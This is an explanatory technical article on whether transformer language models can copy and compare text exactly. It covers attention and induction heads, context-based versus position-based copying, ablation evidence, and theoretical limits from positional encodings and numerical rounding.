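# Can transformers copy and compare text exactly, whatever it says?

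## What does it mean to copy or compare text exactly?

Copying a text exactly means reproducing it character for character. Comparing two texts exactly means deciding whether they match in every character. Ordinary software does both with elementary instructions that work whatever the text says. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, has no such instructions. It copies a text the same way it writes an essay, by predicting one small piece at a time.

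Models copy text in many tasks. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists reusing retrieved documents, quoting code or data, and carrying an answer from a model's reasoning into its final response. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds agents that copy parameters from a configuration file into a function call. In most of these cases, a copy with a small error is of little use, since an account number with one wrong digit is a different account number. The natural score is therefore exact match, which counts an output as right only if every character agrees with the source.

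### How a transformer writes text

In *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), Jurafsky and Martin call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Text enters a transformer as tokens, which range from single characters to whole words and come from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 tokens in their English–German system). A language model uses all the tokens available to it, called its context, to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the context and runs the model again. When the model is copying text, the context therefore includes what it has copied so far, and the model uses this to predict the next token of the copy.

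Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, a vector. Attention is the operation that moves information from one position to another. For every position the model computes a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like a label on a drawer, and the value like the drawer's contents. The model takes the dot product of the current query with every key, divides by the square root of the key's length d_k, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax function). The output is the weighted average of the values:

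Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Attention outputs a blend of earlier tokens' values, which is nearly a single token's value when nearly all the weight falls on that token. To copy by attention, a model has to put the weight on the right place in the source and then preserve the information it reads there through to the model's output.

One such operation is an attention head. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which runs several heads in parallel and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers in each half of their translation model, with eight heads per layer, and current models use many more. In a language model, a mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

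The attention formula doesn't depend on token order, so shuffling the keys and values together doesn't change the output. Transformers therefore usually add a positional encoding, which indicates each token's position. The original design added sine and cosine waves of the position to each token's vector. RoPE, which Wen and colleagues report is used in most leading models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that position affects the attention score only through the distance between two tokens. ALiBi reduces the score by a penalty that grows with distance. NoPE uses no positional encoding, so only the mask provides some indirect information about order.

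### The two tasks

Guo and colleagues define a copy task in which the model's context holds a start marker, a source s₁ … s_L, a marker for the end of the input, and a cue to copy. The model must produce s₁ … s_L followed by a stop token. Once it has correctly written k tokens, the correct next token is s_{k+1} if k < L, and the stop token if k = L.

Definitions of exact copying differ on whether the model must also produce a stop token at the right point. Suppose the source is the letter *a* five hundred times, one token per letter. The model can continue the copy by writing another *a* each time, so the only difficulty is stopping after the five hundredth. *Repeat After Me* (2024), which compares transformers with models that keep a fixed-size summary of what they have read, measures copying error in its theory over only the first L output tokens, where L is the length of the source. A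 copy that runs past the end can therefore pass under that measure but fail under a definition that includes the stop token. Wen and colleagues also count reproduction with small changes of format as copying. One of their tests supplies comma-separated measurements and asks for the same numbers as a Python list.

In the equality task, the model reads two strings, x and y, with a separator between them, and answers "same" or "different". The right answer is "same" only if the strings have equal length and x_i = y_i at every position i. This single answer depends on all the comparisons, whereas in copying each output depends on one place in the source. The right answer for two long contracts that differ by one "not" is "different", even though they may agree in more than 99.9% of their tokens.

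Scores for copying and comparing have to be interpreted differently. Random guessing gets half the answers right on a comparison test with as many equal pairs as unequal ones, but it has almost no chance of copying a thousand random tokens correctly. Comparison scores also depend on how the unequal pairs are chosen. Two random strings differ almost everywhere, so a model that compared only the first few tokens would score almost perfectly on them. Testing whether a model compares the whole text requires pairs that differ in only one token, at an unpredictable position.

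Copying and comparing text are different from reciting training data. A model may write out the opening of a famous speech because training left the words in its weights, even if the speech isn't in the context. Copying starts from text in the context, which may be entirely new. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same distinction when it contrasts in-weights knowledge with learning from the context, and it attributes some reasoning errors to models relying on their weights when they should use the context. In copying, the two conflict whenever the source is an altered version of something familiar. For example, if a prompt contains a well-known poem with one word changed, a model that recites the poem will write the original word instead of copying the changed one.

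### Three ways content could matter

Copying is content-independent if it works equally well whatever the symbols are, however often they repeat, and whatever they mean. Ordinary software copies text this way, and the question is whether a transformer can too. A copying method can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other two.

Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers on logic puzzles, then tested them on puzzles with variable names that had never occurred in training. The models had trouble writing those names even though they appeared in the puzzle. Part of the cause is the final layer, which holds one vector per vocabulary token and uses it to score that token as the next output. Once a model fits its training data well, weight decay (a standard penalty that shrinks weights) makes the vectors of never-used tokens nearly identical, so the model can hardly distinguish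 those tokens. The vectors of the 99 tokens that Google left unused in its Gemma 3 models are also crowded together. This is an extreme case, because entirely unused tokens are rare in practice. An odd surname or serial number is usually split into familiar pieces.

Repetition can cause copying errors even when the symbols are familiar. Guo and colleagues found that frontier models copy random lowercase letters almost flawlessly but often write too many or too few letters when copying a long run of one letter. In a random string, the last few letters written usually occur at only one place in the source, so a model can use them to find where to continue, but in a run of identical letters they occur everywhere. Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000, then flipped each symbol with some probability. The three frontier models they tested made exact copies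 less often when more of the blocks survived intact.

How well a model copies a text may also depend on what the text means, or at least on whether it reads like ordinary prose. *Repeat After Me* compares how well pretrained models copy passages from the web with how well they copy the same passages with the words shuffled, which keeps the choice and frequency of words fixed. Both transformers and fixed-summary models did worse on the shuffled text. The paper's explanation is that natural language compresses well and therefore takes up less memory. That explanation concerns predictability more than meaning, though the two are hard to separate in real text.

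### Why small error rates matter

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability q and its errors are independent. A copy of n tokens is then exact with probability qⁿ. For small error rates, this is close to e^(−n(1−q)), where n(1−q) is the expected number of errors. To keep the same chance of a perfect copy when the text is ten times as long, the model's error rate must be about a tenth as large.

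| Per-token accuracy q | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that copies each token correctly 999 times in 1,000 would make at least one error in nearly two thirds of its thousand-token copies. A score that gives credit for partial agreement would hide these failures. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, found the same gap between partial and exact scores on a geometric task. They trained a network on lists of 5 to 50 points to pick out the ones that form the outline a rubber band would make around them all. The network found the exact outline in 69.6% of cases at 50 points, 22.1% at 200 and 1.3% at 500, while the area it covered stayed above 99% of the true area throughout.

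Real errors are not independent, so qⁿ is a useful baseline but a poor prediction. The share of copies that are entirely correct always equals the product q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n, where q_k is the share of copies that get token k right among those that were right up to that point. Using qⁿ assumes that all these factors are equal. In a run of identical letters, they may all be close to one until the stop token, where the factor drops sharply. Accuracy can also fall abruptly as length increases. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) describes pretrained models trained further to copy random strings of at most 50 tokens. On longer strings, their accuracy stayed near 100% up to a threshold that varied by model and then fell abruptly, whereas qⁿ would have declined smoothly.

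Dependence between errors can also make exact copies more common than qⁿ predicts. If copies of thousand-token documents average one error each and the errors are independent, about 37% of the copies are perfect. If one copy in ten has ten errors and the rest have none, 90% are perfect. The average per-token accuracy is 0.999 in both cases, and in the second it doesn't show which copies contain the errors.

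### From the identity function to copy networks

Doubts about whether neural networks really learn to copy predate the transformer. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained a small network with ten inputs and ten outputs on the identity function, f(x) = x, using binary numbers. When training covered all 1,024 possible numbers, the network learned to reproduce them. When it covered only even numbers, whose last digit is 0, the network reproduced the other digits of odd numbers but put a 0 at the end. Adding hidden layers or units, or changing the learning rate, made no difference. People who see a few examples with even numbers, by contrast, expect a string of ones to be returned unchanged.

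Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, traces this to the standard training rule, which changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the input it comes from. Connections from an input that is always 0 therefore never change. The connections into each output adjust only to that output's errors, so nothing the network learns about copying the first nine digits carries over to the tenth. An operation over a variable, by contrast, applies to any value, familiar or not. In a similar test with words, Marcus used sentences such as "a rose is a rose" to train a simple recurrent network (one that reads word by word and feeds its previous state back in). The trained network did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

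*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) later proved the limitation formally and argued that extra hidden layers alone do not remove it. This limitation has two serious qualifications. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, grants that success depends heavily on how one represents the problem. His own earlier work gives the example of a network that encodes a whole number in a single input and can copy any number with one connection of weight 1. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) adds that the missing bias towards identity is unsurprising in systems designed for general associations, such as the mapping from pixels to digit names, which involves no identity function.

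The argument applies only partly to transformers. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying at one position can be used at others, and attention can retrieve a token from any position. But each token still has its own vector, much as each word had its own node in Marcus's recurrent network, and the trouble that Lazić and colleagues found with unseen tokens looks like the same problem as with "blicket".

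Between 2015 and 2017 several groups addressed the practical difficulty by building copying into their networks. The pointer network of Vinyals and colleagues uses its attention weights as the output. It selects a position in the input, so it cannot produce anything that is not there. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, combined that idea with ordinary generation. Their CopyNet scores every vocabulary word in a generate mode and every source word in a copy mode, then converts both sets of scores into a single probability distribution. They tested it on artificial rules that embed a random sequence of 1 to 15 symbols in a fixed frame. When the rule was to reproduce one sequence once, a plain recurrent network got 3.3% of the outputs exactly right, the same kind of network with attention got 69.4%, and CopyNet got 93.7%. With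 two sequences to reproduce, the figures fell to 0.0%, 2.6% and 77.5%, so even a mechanism built for copying did not always copy exactly.

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, made the choice between the two modes explicit in a system for summarizing news. At each step their pointer-generator network computes a number p_gen between 0 and 1. The probability of writing word w is then

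P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (attention on all occurrences of w in the source)

Because the second term covers every word in the source, the network can write words outside its vocabulary. The baseline wrote "UNK", for unknown, in place of the name Muhammadu Buhari, and the pointer-generator wrote the name. The pointer mechanism added 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21 million.

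Standard transformers have no separate switch for choosing between copying a token and generating one. Their vocabularies contain pieces small enough to spell almost any name, which removed the most obvious reason for having a switch. They learn to copy without it, often through what researchers call induction heads. The drawback is that the model produces copied and invented tokens in the same way, by choosing from its whole vocabulary, so the output doesn't show which tokens were copied.

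## How does a transformer find the next token to copy?

At each step of copying, a transformer computes where the next token is in the source from the tokens in its context and their positions. It has no built-in pointer that moves along the source as the copy grows. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from studying individual attention heads in trained models.

### The induction circuit

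The best-understood mechanism uses two heads in different layers. Researchers at Anthropic found it in 2021, in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then traced it through the training of 34 models. Suppose the context contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again, and that each word is one token.

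1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that neighbour to the position's vector. The vector at "Dursley" now contains both its own token and the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query from the current token, the second "Mrs". Its keys come from the records written in step 1, so the query matches the key at "Dursley".
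3. The head reads the value at that position, which identifies the token "Dursley", and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next output.

Once the model has written "Dursley", that becomes the current token, and the same steps find the token that followed it earlier. By repeating these steps, the circuit can reproduce a whole passage.

A single ordinary layer can't do this, because each key describes only its own token and the match depends on the token before. Olsson and colleagues found that in ordinary models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models never showed this sudden improvement. To test the explanation, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before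 it. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement too.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test on random tokens. They give the model a random sequence followed by an exact copy of it. In the second copy, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy and raise that token's score. The rule can also cause errors when a pattern doesn't repeat. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". As induction heads formed, the models got worse at predicting that "Potter" because they now predicted "Dursley" instead.

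Few heads pass the test, and the number depends on how strict the test is. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct meet both conditions. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a single induction score. Those models copied random sequences less well the farther the repeat was from the original.

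Induction is also rarely a head's only function. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of every head in Mistral-7B into twelve operations while the model read passages from novels. Only one of the 1,024 heads used nearly all its attention for a single operation. About 60% of all attention went to "sinks", such as the marker that starts the text. When a head has no useful token to attend to, its attention goes to a sink because its attention weights must add up to one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the induction mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

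### Matching the text or counting the place

Context-based copying finds the next token by matching the last few tokens written against the source. Induction is its simplest form. Position-based copying instead uses the token's place in the source, so after copying seven tokens it takes the eighth, whatever the tokens are.

The string *a b a c a b a d* shows the difference. Suppose each letter is one token and the model has correctly written *a b a c a b a*. Only the final *d* is missing.

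| Number of tokens matched | Text matched | What follows it in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b, c or d |
| 2 | b a | c or d |
| 3 | a b a | c or d |
| 4 | c a b a | d |

Matching three tokens leaves both *c* and *d* possible, but matching four leaves only *d*. The context also contains the unfinished copy, which begins *a b a c*. A head that attended equally to what followed all three earlier cases of *a b a* would therefore put two thirds of its weight on *c*, the wrong token.

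When the copy contains only its first three letters, *a b a*, the next letter could again be *c* or *d*, and there is no fourth letter to match. Context matching can still succeed if the model treats the marker before the copy as equivalent to the marker before the source.

Longer strings of this kind need longer matches. Each step adds a new letter and then repeats everything before it. If *e* follows *a b a c a b a d a b a c a b a*, finding it takes a match of eight tokens. By the 1,024th token, the required match is 512 tokens long. Wen and colleagues build some of their test strings this way, but with only two symbols and the middle one chosen at random. Random text is much easier because short runs rarely repeat. In 1,000 random lowercase letters, a given run of four has only about a 0.2% chance of appearing elsewhere.

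Position-based copying can handle all of these strings, but the distance to the right token depends on the length of the source. With one marker between the source and the copy, the next token to copy is always n positions behind the last token in the context, where n is the source's length. The distance is eight for the string above and nine for a string with one more letter. RoPE makes it easy to attend a fixed distance back, but here the model first has to infer the distance. Wen and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to do so in principle, at least up to some length.

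A model can use position information and still find the token to copy by matching content. Olsson and colleagues report signs of such a mechanism in GPT-2, an older model that adds position information to each token's vector. One head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position. An induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Because the first step matches content, repeated text can still mislead the model.

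### Which method do trained models use?

Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models mix the two methods, and they looked for both in a model small enough to inspect. The model used RoPE and had two attention heads in the first layer and one in the second. They trained it to copy strings of 1 to 100 symbols drawn from two kinds, often with one kind much more common than the other, and plotted where each head attended.

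In the first layer, part of the attention formed horizontal stripes on the markers around the source. These markers are at known places in the prompt, so the model could work out position by attending to them. Other attention formed diagonal lines at a constant distance behind the current token, which Wen and colleagues interpret as induction-style matching. They also examined the second layer's attention on a 100-symbol string that the model had copied wrongly. The head attended to the correct places but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby.

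The diagonals are weaker evidence than the stripes. During a correct copy, the right source token is always the same distance back, so either method can produce a diagonal. The methods behave differently when a match is ambiguous or when the source has an unfamiliar length. In the same experiments, models trained on strings in which every symbol was equally likely copied such strings perfectly but did poorly when one symbol dominated. This is stronger evidence than the diagonals, because context matching would fail in the same way.

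In larger models, the heads don't follow a simple matching rule. Oskin identified 107 heads in Mistral-7B that respond strongly when one token matches, and 101 of them respond at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches. But a rule that always chose the earlier occurrence with the longest match agreed with the model's main copying heads only about half the time. When the heads disagreed with the rule and were right, they usually copied from an occurrence whose preceding token didn't match. These figures come from predicting the text of novels, where a looser match may well give a better guess. In exact copying, there is only one right place to read from, and a looser match could lead the heads to the wrong one.

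Position can also guide copying without any counting. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied small models that write out their working on arithmetic problems, and inserted a wrong number after the working, just before the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B gave that number as their answer 87–95% of the time. Which number they gave depended on both the inserted number's place and whether the text presented it as an answer. A bare number in the same place misled Qwen 45% of the time and Llama 26%, and a number introduced by "Note:" misled them 21% and 34% of the time. Gemma-2-2B copied the wrong number only 12–19% of the time.

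### Copying forwards and backwards

An induction head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but copying a string in reverse requires the token that came before it. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, describe an anti-induction head that retrieves this token. Both kinds of head rely on a record, stored at each position, of the preceding token. An induction head uses the record to find the position to copy from. An anti-induction head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the preceding token recorded there. In their formal analysis, neither direction is harder than the other.

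Pretrained models nevertheless did better in one direction. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion), both with and without instruction training. In the retrieval tasks, the model received a string and a query token and had to return the token just to the right or left of the query. If the query appeared several times, the task specified the first or last occurrence. In the copying tasks, the model had to reproduce a string, with or without repeated tokens, forwards or backwards. The strings had 10 to 50 tokens.

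Every model did better to the right than to the left, and better forwards than backwards. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so words such as "left" and "backwards" can't explain it. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary text favors induction over anti-induction. This is supported by their finding that the gap largely disappeared when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 further on the individual tasks. Training on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

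They also tested whether the models depend on these mechanisms by blocking the path that each one uses, rather than deleting whole heads. To disable induction, for example, they stopped each source token from passing its identity to the next position, then used the altered keys when positions in the copy attended to the source. Forward copying collapsed, while backward copying hardly changed. Blocking the anti-induction path had the opposite effect. In the further-trained models, accuracy on the affected task fell to zero.

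This is strong evidence that the models match context, but only for an easy case. No token appeared twice in the strings used for the blocking experiment, so matching one token was always enough. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models choose between several matches. Their errors suggest that copying fails at this choice, since almost all mistakes in longer filler text began at tokens with more than one possible successor.

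The gap between directions also appeared in a more practical task. Veitsman and colleagues generated histories for Git, a system programmers use to track changes to code. Each history listed 10 to 25 changes, called commits, from newest to oldest, each with a random seven-character identifier and a short message. The model had to list the commits in the same order to undo them, or in reverse to apply them to another version of the code. Llama 3 models were almost perfect in the original order but less accurate in reverse. The Qwen models scored 10% or less even on histories of five commits, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

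This task changes only the order of the lines. The text within each line, including its identifier, still runs forwards. A model can therefore be good at copying within a line and still move to the wrong line next.

### Finding a passage, and copying its meaning

Quoting an answer from a long document adds another difficulty. Before the model has written any of the quotation, it has nothing to match except the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied this with a test that hides a sentence, the needle, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asks a question about it. They gave each head a retrieval score:

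retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copied) / (all needle tokens)

A head gets credit for a token if, when the model writes that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the needle. Only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Models derived from the same base model had largely the same retrieval heads, even after training for longer contexts or chat. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same kind of score.

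Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every tested model's score on the needle test below 50%. Disabling random heads did much less harm. As more retrieval heads were disabled, the models first left out parts of the needle and later made up fluent answers. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and a model without its retrieval heads answered with the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

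The retrieval score shows that a head attended to the right token, but it doesn't show how the head found it. Veitsman and colleagues expect retrieval heads to overlap with induction heads in forward copying and with anti-induction heads in backward copying, but they didn't measure the overlap.

When the text has meaning, a model can also copy more than one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads for copying tokens and for copying meanings in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They identified these heads by saving each head's output while a model read a repeated sequence, then inserting it into a run where the sequence didn't repeat. Token heads made the next token more likely, while concept heads made the later part of a word more likely before the model had written the first part. For "windowpane", split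 into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window" and a concept head attends to "ane", where information about the whole word tends to accumulate.

The researchers then replaced each selected head's output with its average on unrelated text. Without token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and copy lists of English words. Without concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy exactly. Two other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads had a less clear effect in a fourth, Pythia-6.9B.

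When a model copies whole sentences through the concept route, it can keep the meaning but lose the exact wording. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact expression that does the same thing. Such copies fail an exact-match test but are easy to mistake for correct ones. The experiment doesn't show how often an intact model makes this kind of error, because the researchers had disabled the heads that normally prevent it.

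### What removing a head can show

Disabling part of a model, known as ablation, can show that the model relies on that part, which an attention map can't show. If copying fails without a head but still works without comparable heads, the model was relying on that head to copy, though it may have been relying on other parts just as much. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removes the strongest induction head from small open models, then separately removes the feed-forward network in the same layer. Removing the network hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the paper's score for using context fell by 2.16 without the network and by 1.41 without the head.

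A head can also matter even when removing it changes nothing, because another part of the model may do the same work. For example, the nonsense lists of Feucht and colleagues show that token heads play a part in exact copying, but tests on their English word lists alone would miss this.

The result also depends on how a head is removed. In two layers of Mistral-7B, Oskin took the attention that a head normally puts on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. This did more harm than switching the head off, so part of the damage from an ablation can come from the unusual signals that the rest of the model receives.

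The evidence is also less direct for large models. Olsson and colleagues ablated single heads more than 50,000 times, but never in their largest models. Wen and colleagues studied only the outputs of frontier models, so they had to infer from how accuracy falls with length and repetition that these models mix context and position.

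## Can a transformer copy every string in principle?

A transformer can copy every string up to any chosen length if its designers can make it larger or more precise as that length grows. No transformer with fixed weights can do so for all lengths. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that if the weights have a fixed maximum size, attention scores stay within some range, say from −B to B. Softmax can then give any one of L tokens at most e^(2B)/L of the attention. With B = 5 and a million tokens, that limit is about 2%, and it keeps shrinking as the text grows.

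It is therefore useful to ask what a model needs to copy texts of a given length. Guo and colleagues choose a maximum length N, the "design horizon", and require one set of weights to copy every source of up to N tokens. This is hard because the same weights must work for all lengths. For one known source length and one step of the copy, a single connection from the right place in the input to the output would be enough.

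Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that what a transformer can compute depends on the precision of its numbers, the type of attention and the positional encoding. Each theorem below therefore applies only to certain designs, and is about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them.

### Matching phrases that never repeat

*Repeat After Me* proves that context-based copying can work for very long strings if no phrase repeats. Let D be the number of possible tokens and n the length of the phrases that the model matches. For any n, a two-layer transformer whose width grows in proportion to n log D can copy strings of 2n to Dⁿ tokens. Its error rate is below the probability that some phrase of n tokens occurs twice in the source.

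The construction uses Hard-ALiBi, a variant of ALiBi. Some heads attend only to the last few tokens, with equal weight, while the others have no positional information.

1. In the first layer, the heads have windows of one token, two tokens, three tokens and so on. Each outputs the average of the vectors in its window. Three times the three-token average, minus twice the two-token average, leaves only the vector of the third token from the end. By such subtractions, the layer recovers each of the last n tokens in order.
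2. Every position then has a key that encodes the n tokens before it and a query that encodes the n tokens ending at it. The paper calls this hashing, because a code of fixed size stands for a whole phrase.
3. In the second layer, the query from the last token written matches the key at the next token to copy. All n tokens agree there, so the score is n. At every other position at least one token differs and the score is lower. Multiplying all scores by a large constant puts nearly all the attention on the match.

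The first n tokens of the copy don't have a full phrase before them, so the construction uses the distance from the markers at the start of the source and the start of the copy. Even this method therefore needs a little position information.

In random text of L tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of D, the chance that a phrase of n tokens repeats is below L²/Dⁿ. For 1,000 random lowercase letters, this bound is 8.4% with phrases of five letters, 0.3% with six and 0.0005% with eight. Each extra letter divides the bound by 26, so the phrase length and the model's width only have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

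The guarantee doesn't cover a run of one letter, because a phrase is certain to repeat. Two identical phrases produce identical keys, so attention splits evenly between them whatever the constant in step 3. Longer phrases would help with mild repetition, but they require a wider model. The nested strings of the previous section need a match of 512 tokens by their 1,024th token, so they would require phrases about that long and a model hundreds of times wider than one that matches single tokens.

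### One layer or two

Position-based copying avoids this problem, but the distance the model must look back depends on the source's length, L. Wen and colleagues study this kind of copying for strings of zeros and ones. Their inputs have some marker tokens before the source and b more between the source and the copy, so the distance is L + b − 1.

Their first theorem is that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant positional encoding can copy all binary strings of up to five symbols. "Shift-invariant" means that the attention score between two tokens depends only on what the tokens are and the distance between them. RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE are shift-invariant, but the original transformer's sine and cosine encoding is not.

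Two short strings show the idea. Suppose there are three markers between source and copy.

| Source | Copied so far | Symbol 7 positions back | Symbol 5 positions back | Correct next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last token is 0 in both cases, so the head forms the same query. The symbol five positions back is also the same in both cases, and so is the symbol seven positions back. But the head has to use the symbol seven positions back for the longer string and the one five positions back for the shorter string, and a single-layer model has no earlier layer to distinguish the two cases.

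The formal proof, which models one attention head with a linear output, has a gap. It compares pairs of prompts that are supposed to differ only at those two distances, but the prompts for the three-symbol strings also differ in a symbol already copied, and the algebra omits this difference. The contradiction still follows if every 0 in the context counts towards writing a 0 and every 1 towards writing a 1, but otherwise the proof needs another step.

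With two layers, Wen and colleagues show that position-based copying is possible. Let ρ be a limit on the overall size of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares). For any ρ above 10,000, there are RoPE frequencies and weights within this limit that copy every binary string of length

L ≤ ρ² / (1000 log ρ).

With natural logarithms, that is about 10,900 symbols for ρ = 10,000 and about 870,000 for ρ = 100,000. The number of dimensions per token stays the same. The construction needs at least two markers before the source and two before the copy, and it uses them as follows.

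1. In the first layer, each source token divides its attention between the last two markers before the source. RoPE makes the division depend on distance. At place i, one marker gets e^(sin iβ) times as much attention as the other, where β is a very small angle. The ratio is different at every place, so it works as a label for the place.
2. Each token of the copy does the same with the last two markers before the copy. Here the distance runs from one marker further back, so token i − 1 of the copy gets the same ratio as token i of the source.
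3. The second layer, which has no positional encoding, attends to the source token whose ratio matches that of the last token written. This is the next token to copy.

The longest permitted string has to fit within an eighth of a turn, so raising the maximum length shrinks the steps between neighboring ratios. The proof guarantees only that the similarity of two different ratios is at least 1/(72L²) below a perfect match, where L is now the maximum length. At 10,000 symbols this gap is about 0.00000000014. The second layer has to magnify it until softmax gives the neighbors almost no weight, so the maximum length the transformer can handle depends on the size of its parameters.

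This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Language models commonly run on 16-bit numbers, which can't represent a difference from 1 that small. The theorem also leaves out the stop token, so the model only has to choose correctly between 0 and 1 until it has copied the whole string.

### How rounding can prevent a model from stopping

Guo and colleagues account for both rounding and the stop token. Their limit applies to models whose only positional information is a number added to the attention score, if that number stops changing beyond some distance. This includes NoPE, which adds nothing, and Hard-ALiBi, as long as its windows are not too long.

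The theorem applies to ALiBi only if the software computes the distance penalty by adding a small amount for each token and rounding after each addition, because the penalty then eventually stops growing. It doesn't apply if the software multiplies the distance by a fixed slope, nor does it apply to RoPE or the original sine and cosine position encodings.

The proof assumes that the computer stores each number in p bits and adds up the attention from left to right, rounding after every addition. Suppose it keeps three significant decimal digits and repeatedly adds 1. Once the total reaches 1,000, the next sum, 1,001, rounds back to 1,000, so the total stays there however many more ones it adds.

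Attention divides one such sum, of the weighted values, by another, of the weights. In a long run of the letter *a*, every distant *a* adds the same amount to each sum, so both sums eventually stop changing. The last few tokens may have different position scores, but the pattern of those scores is the same wherever the run ends. The head's output then no longer depends on the length of the run. The next layer therefore receives identical inputs from the later part of the run, and its sums stop changing somewhat further along. The same happens in every later layer.

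Rounding makes long runs of *a* look the same. Exact arithmetic would preserve the difference in their lengths. If a start marker and k copies of *a* all had the same score, the marker would get 1/(k + 1) of the attention, which is different for every k.

Now suppose the source is *a* repeated L times, where L is above the point at which the last layer stops responding. The model has to write another *a* after L − 1 letters of the copy and stop after L letters, but its prediction is the same in both cases. It therefore either makes a mistake before it completes the run or completes it and keeps writing *a* until its context is full. Making the model wider doesn't help, because the argument holds for any number of heads and dimensions.

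For NoPE, this must happen by a length of D × 2ᵖ, where D is the number of layers. With 32 layers, that is 8,192 tokens for 8-bit numbers and about 2.1 million for 16-bit numbers. The formula counts every value that p bits can represent, so real sums may get stuck much sooner. In bf16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, repeatedly adding one gets stuck at 256. But attention software often keeps its running sums in a more precise format. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument extends to other ways of adding.

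They point out that the predicted failure resembles frontier models' overruns on repeated letters. The resemblance is weak evidence that the cause is the same. Most leading models use RoPE, which the theorem doesn't cover, and some of the failures Guo and colleagues recorded were on runs of only 300 letters. Those models also sometimes stopped too early, which the theorem permits but doesn't explain.

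The limit applies to the Hard-ALiBi design in *Repeat After Me*. This doesn't contradict the paper's guarantee, which covers exact copying only when no phrase repeats.

### Counting places with remainders

Guo and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies every string of up to N tokens, however repetitive, and then stops. For any fixed vocabulary and sufficiently large N, its numbers need on the order of log log N bits and its first layer needs about log N / log log N heads, both of which grow very slowly with N.

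Guo and colleagues' design encodes position by rotating the value vectors. RoPE and ALiBi instead use position to adjust the attention weights, but in a run of identical letters every letter has the same value vector, so moving weight from one *a* to another leaves the output unchanged. Each head in the first layer of the design puts all its attention on the most recent marker, which is the start marker in the source and the copy cue in the copy. The head retrieves that marker's value vector, rotated by an angle proportional to the distance from the marker.

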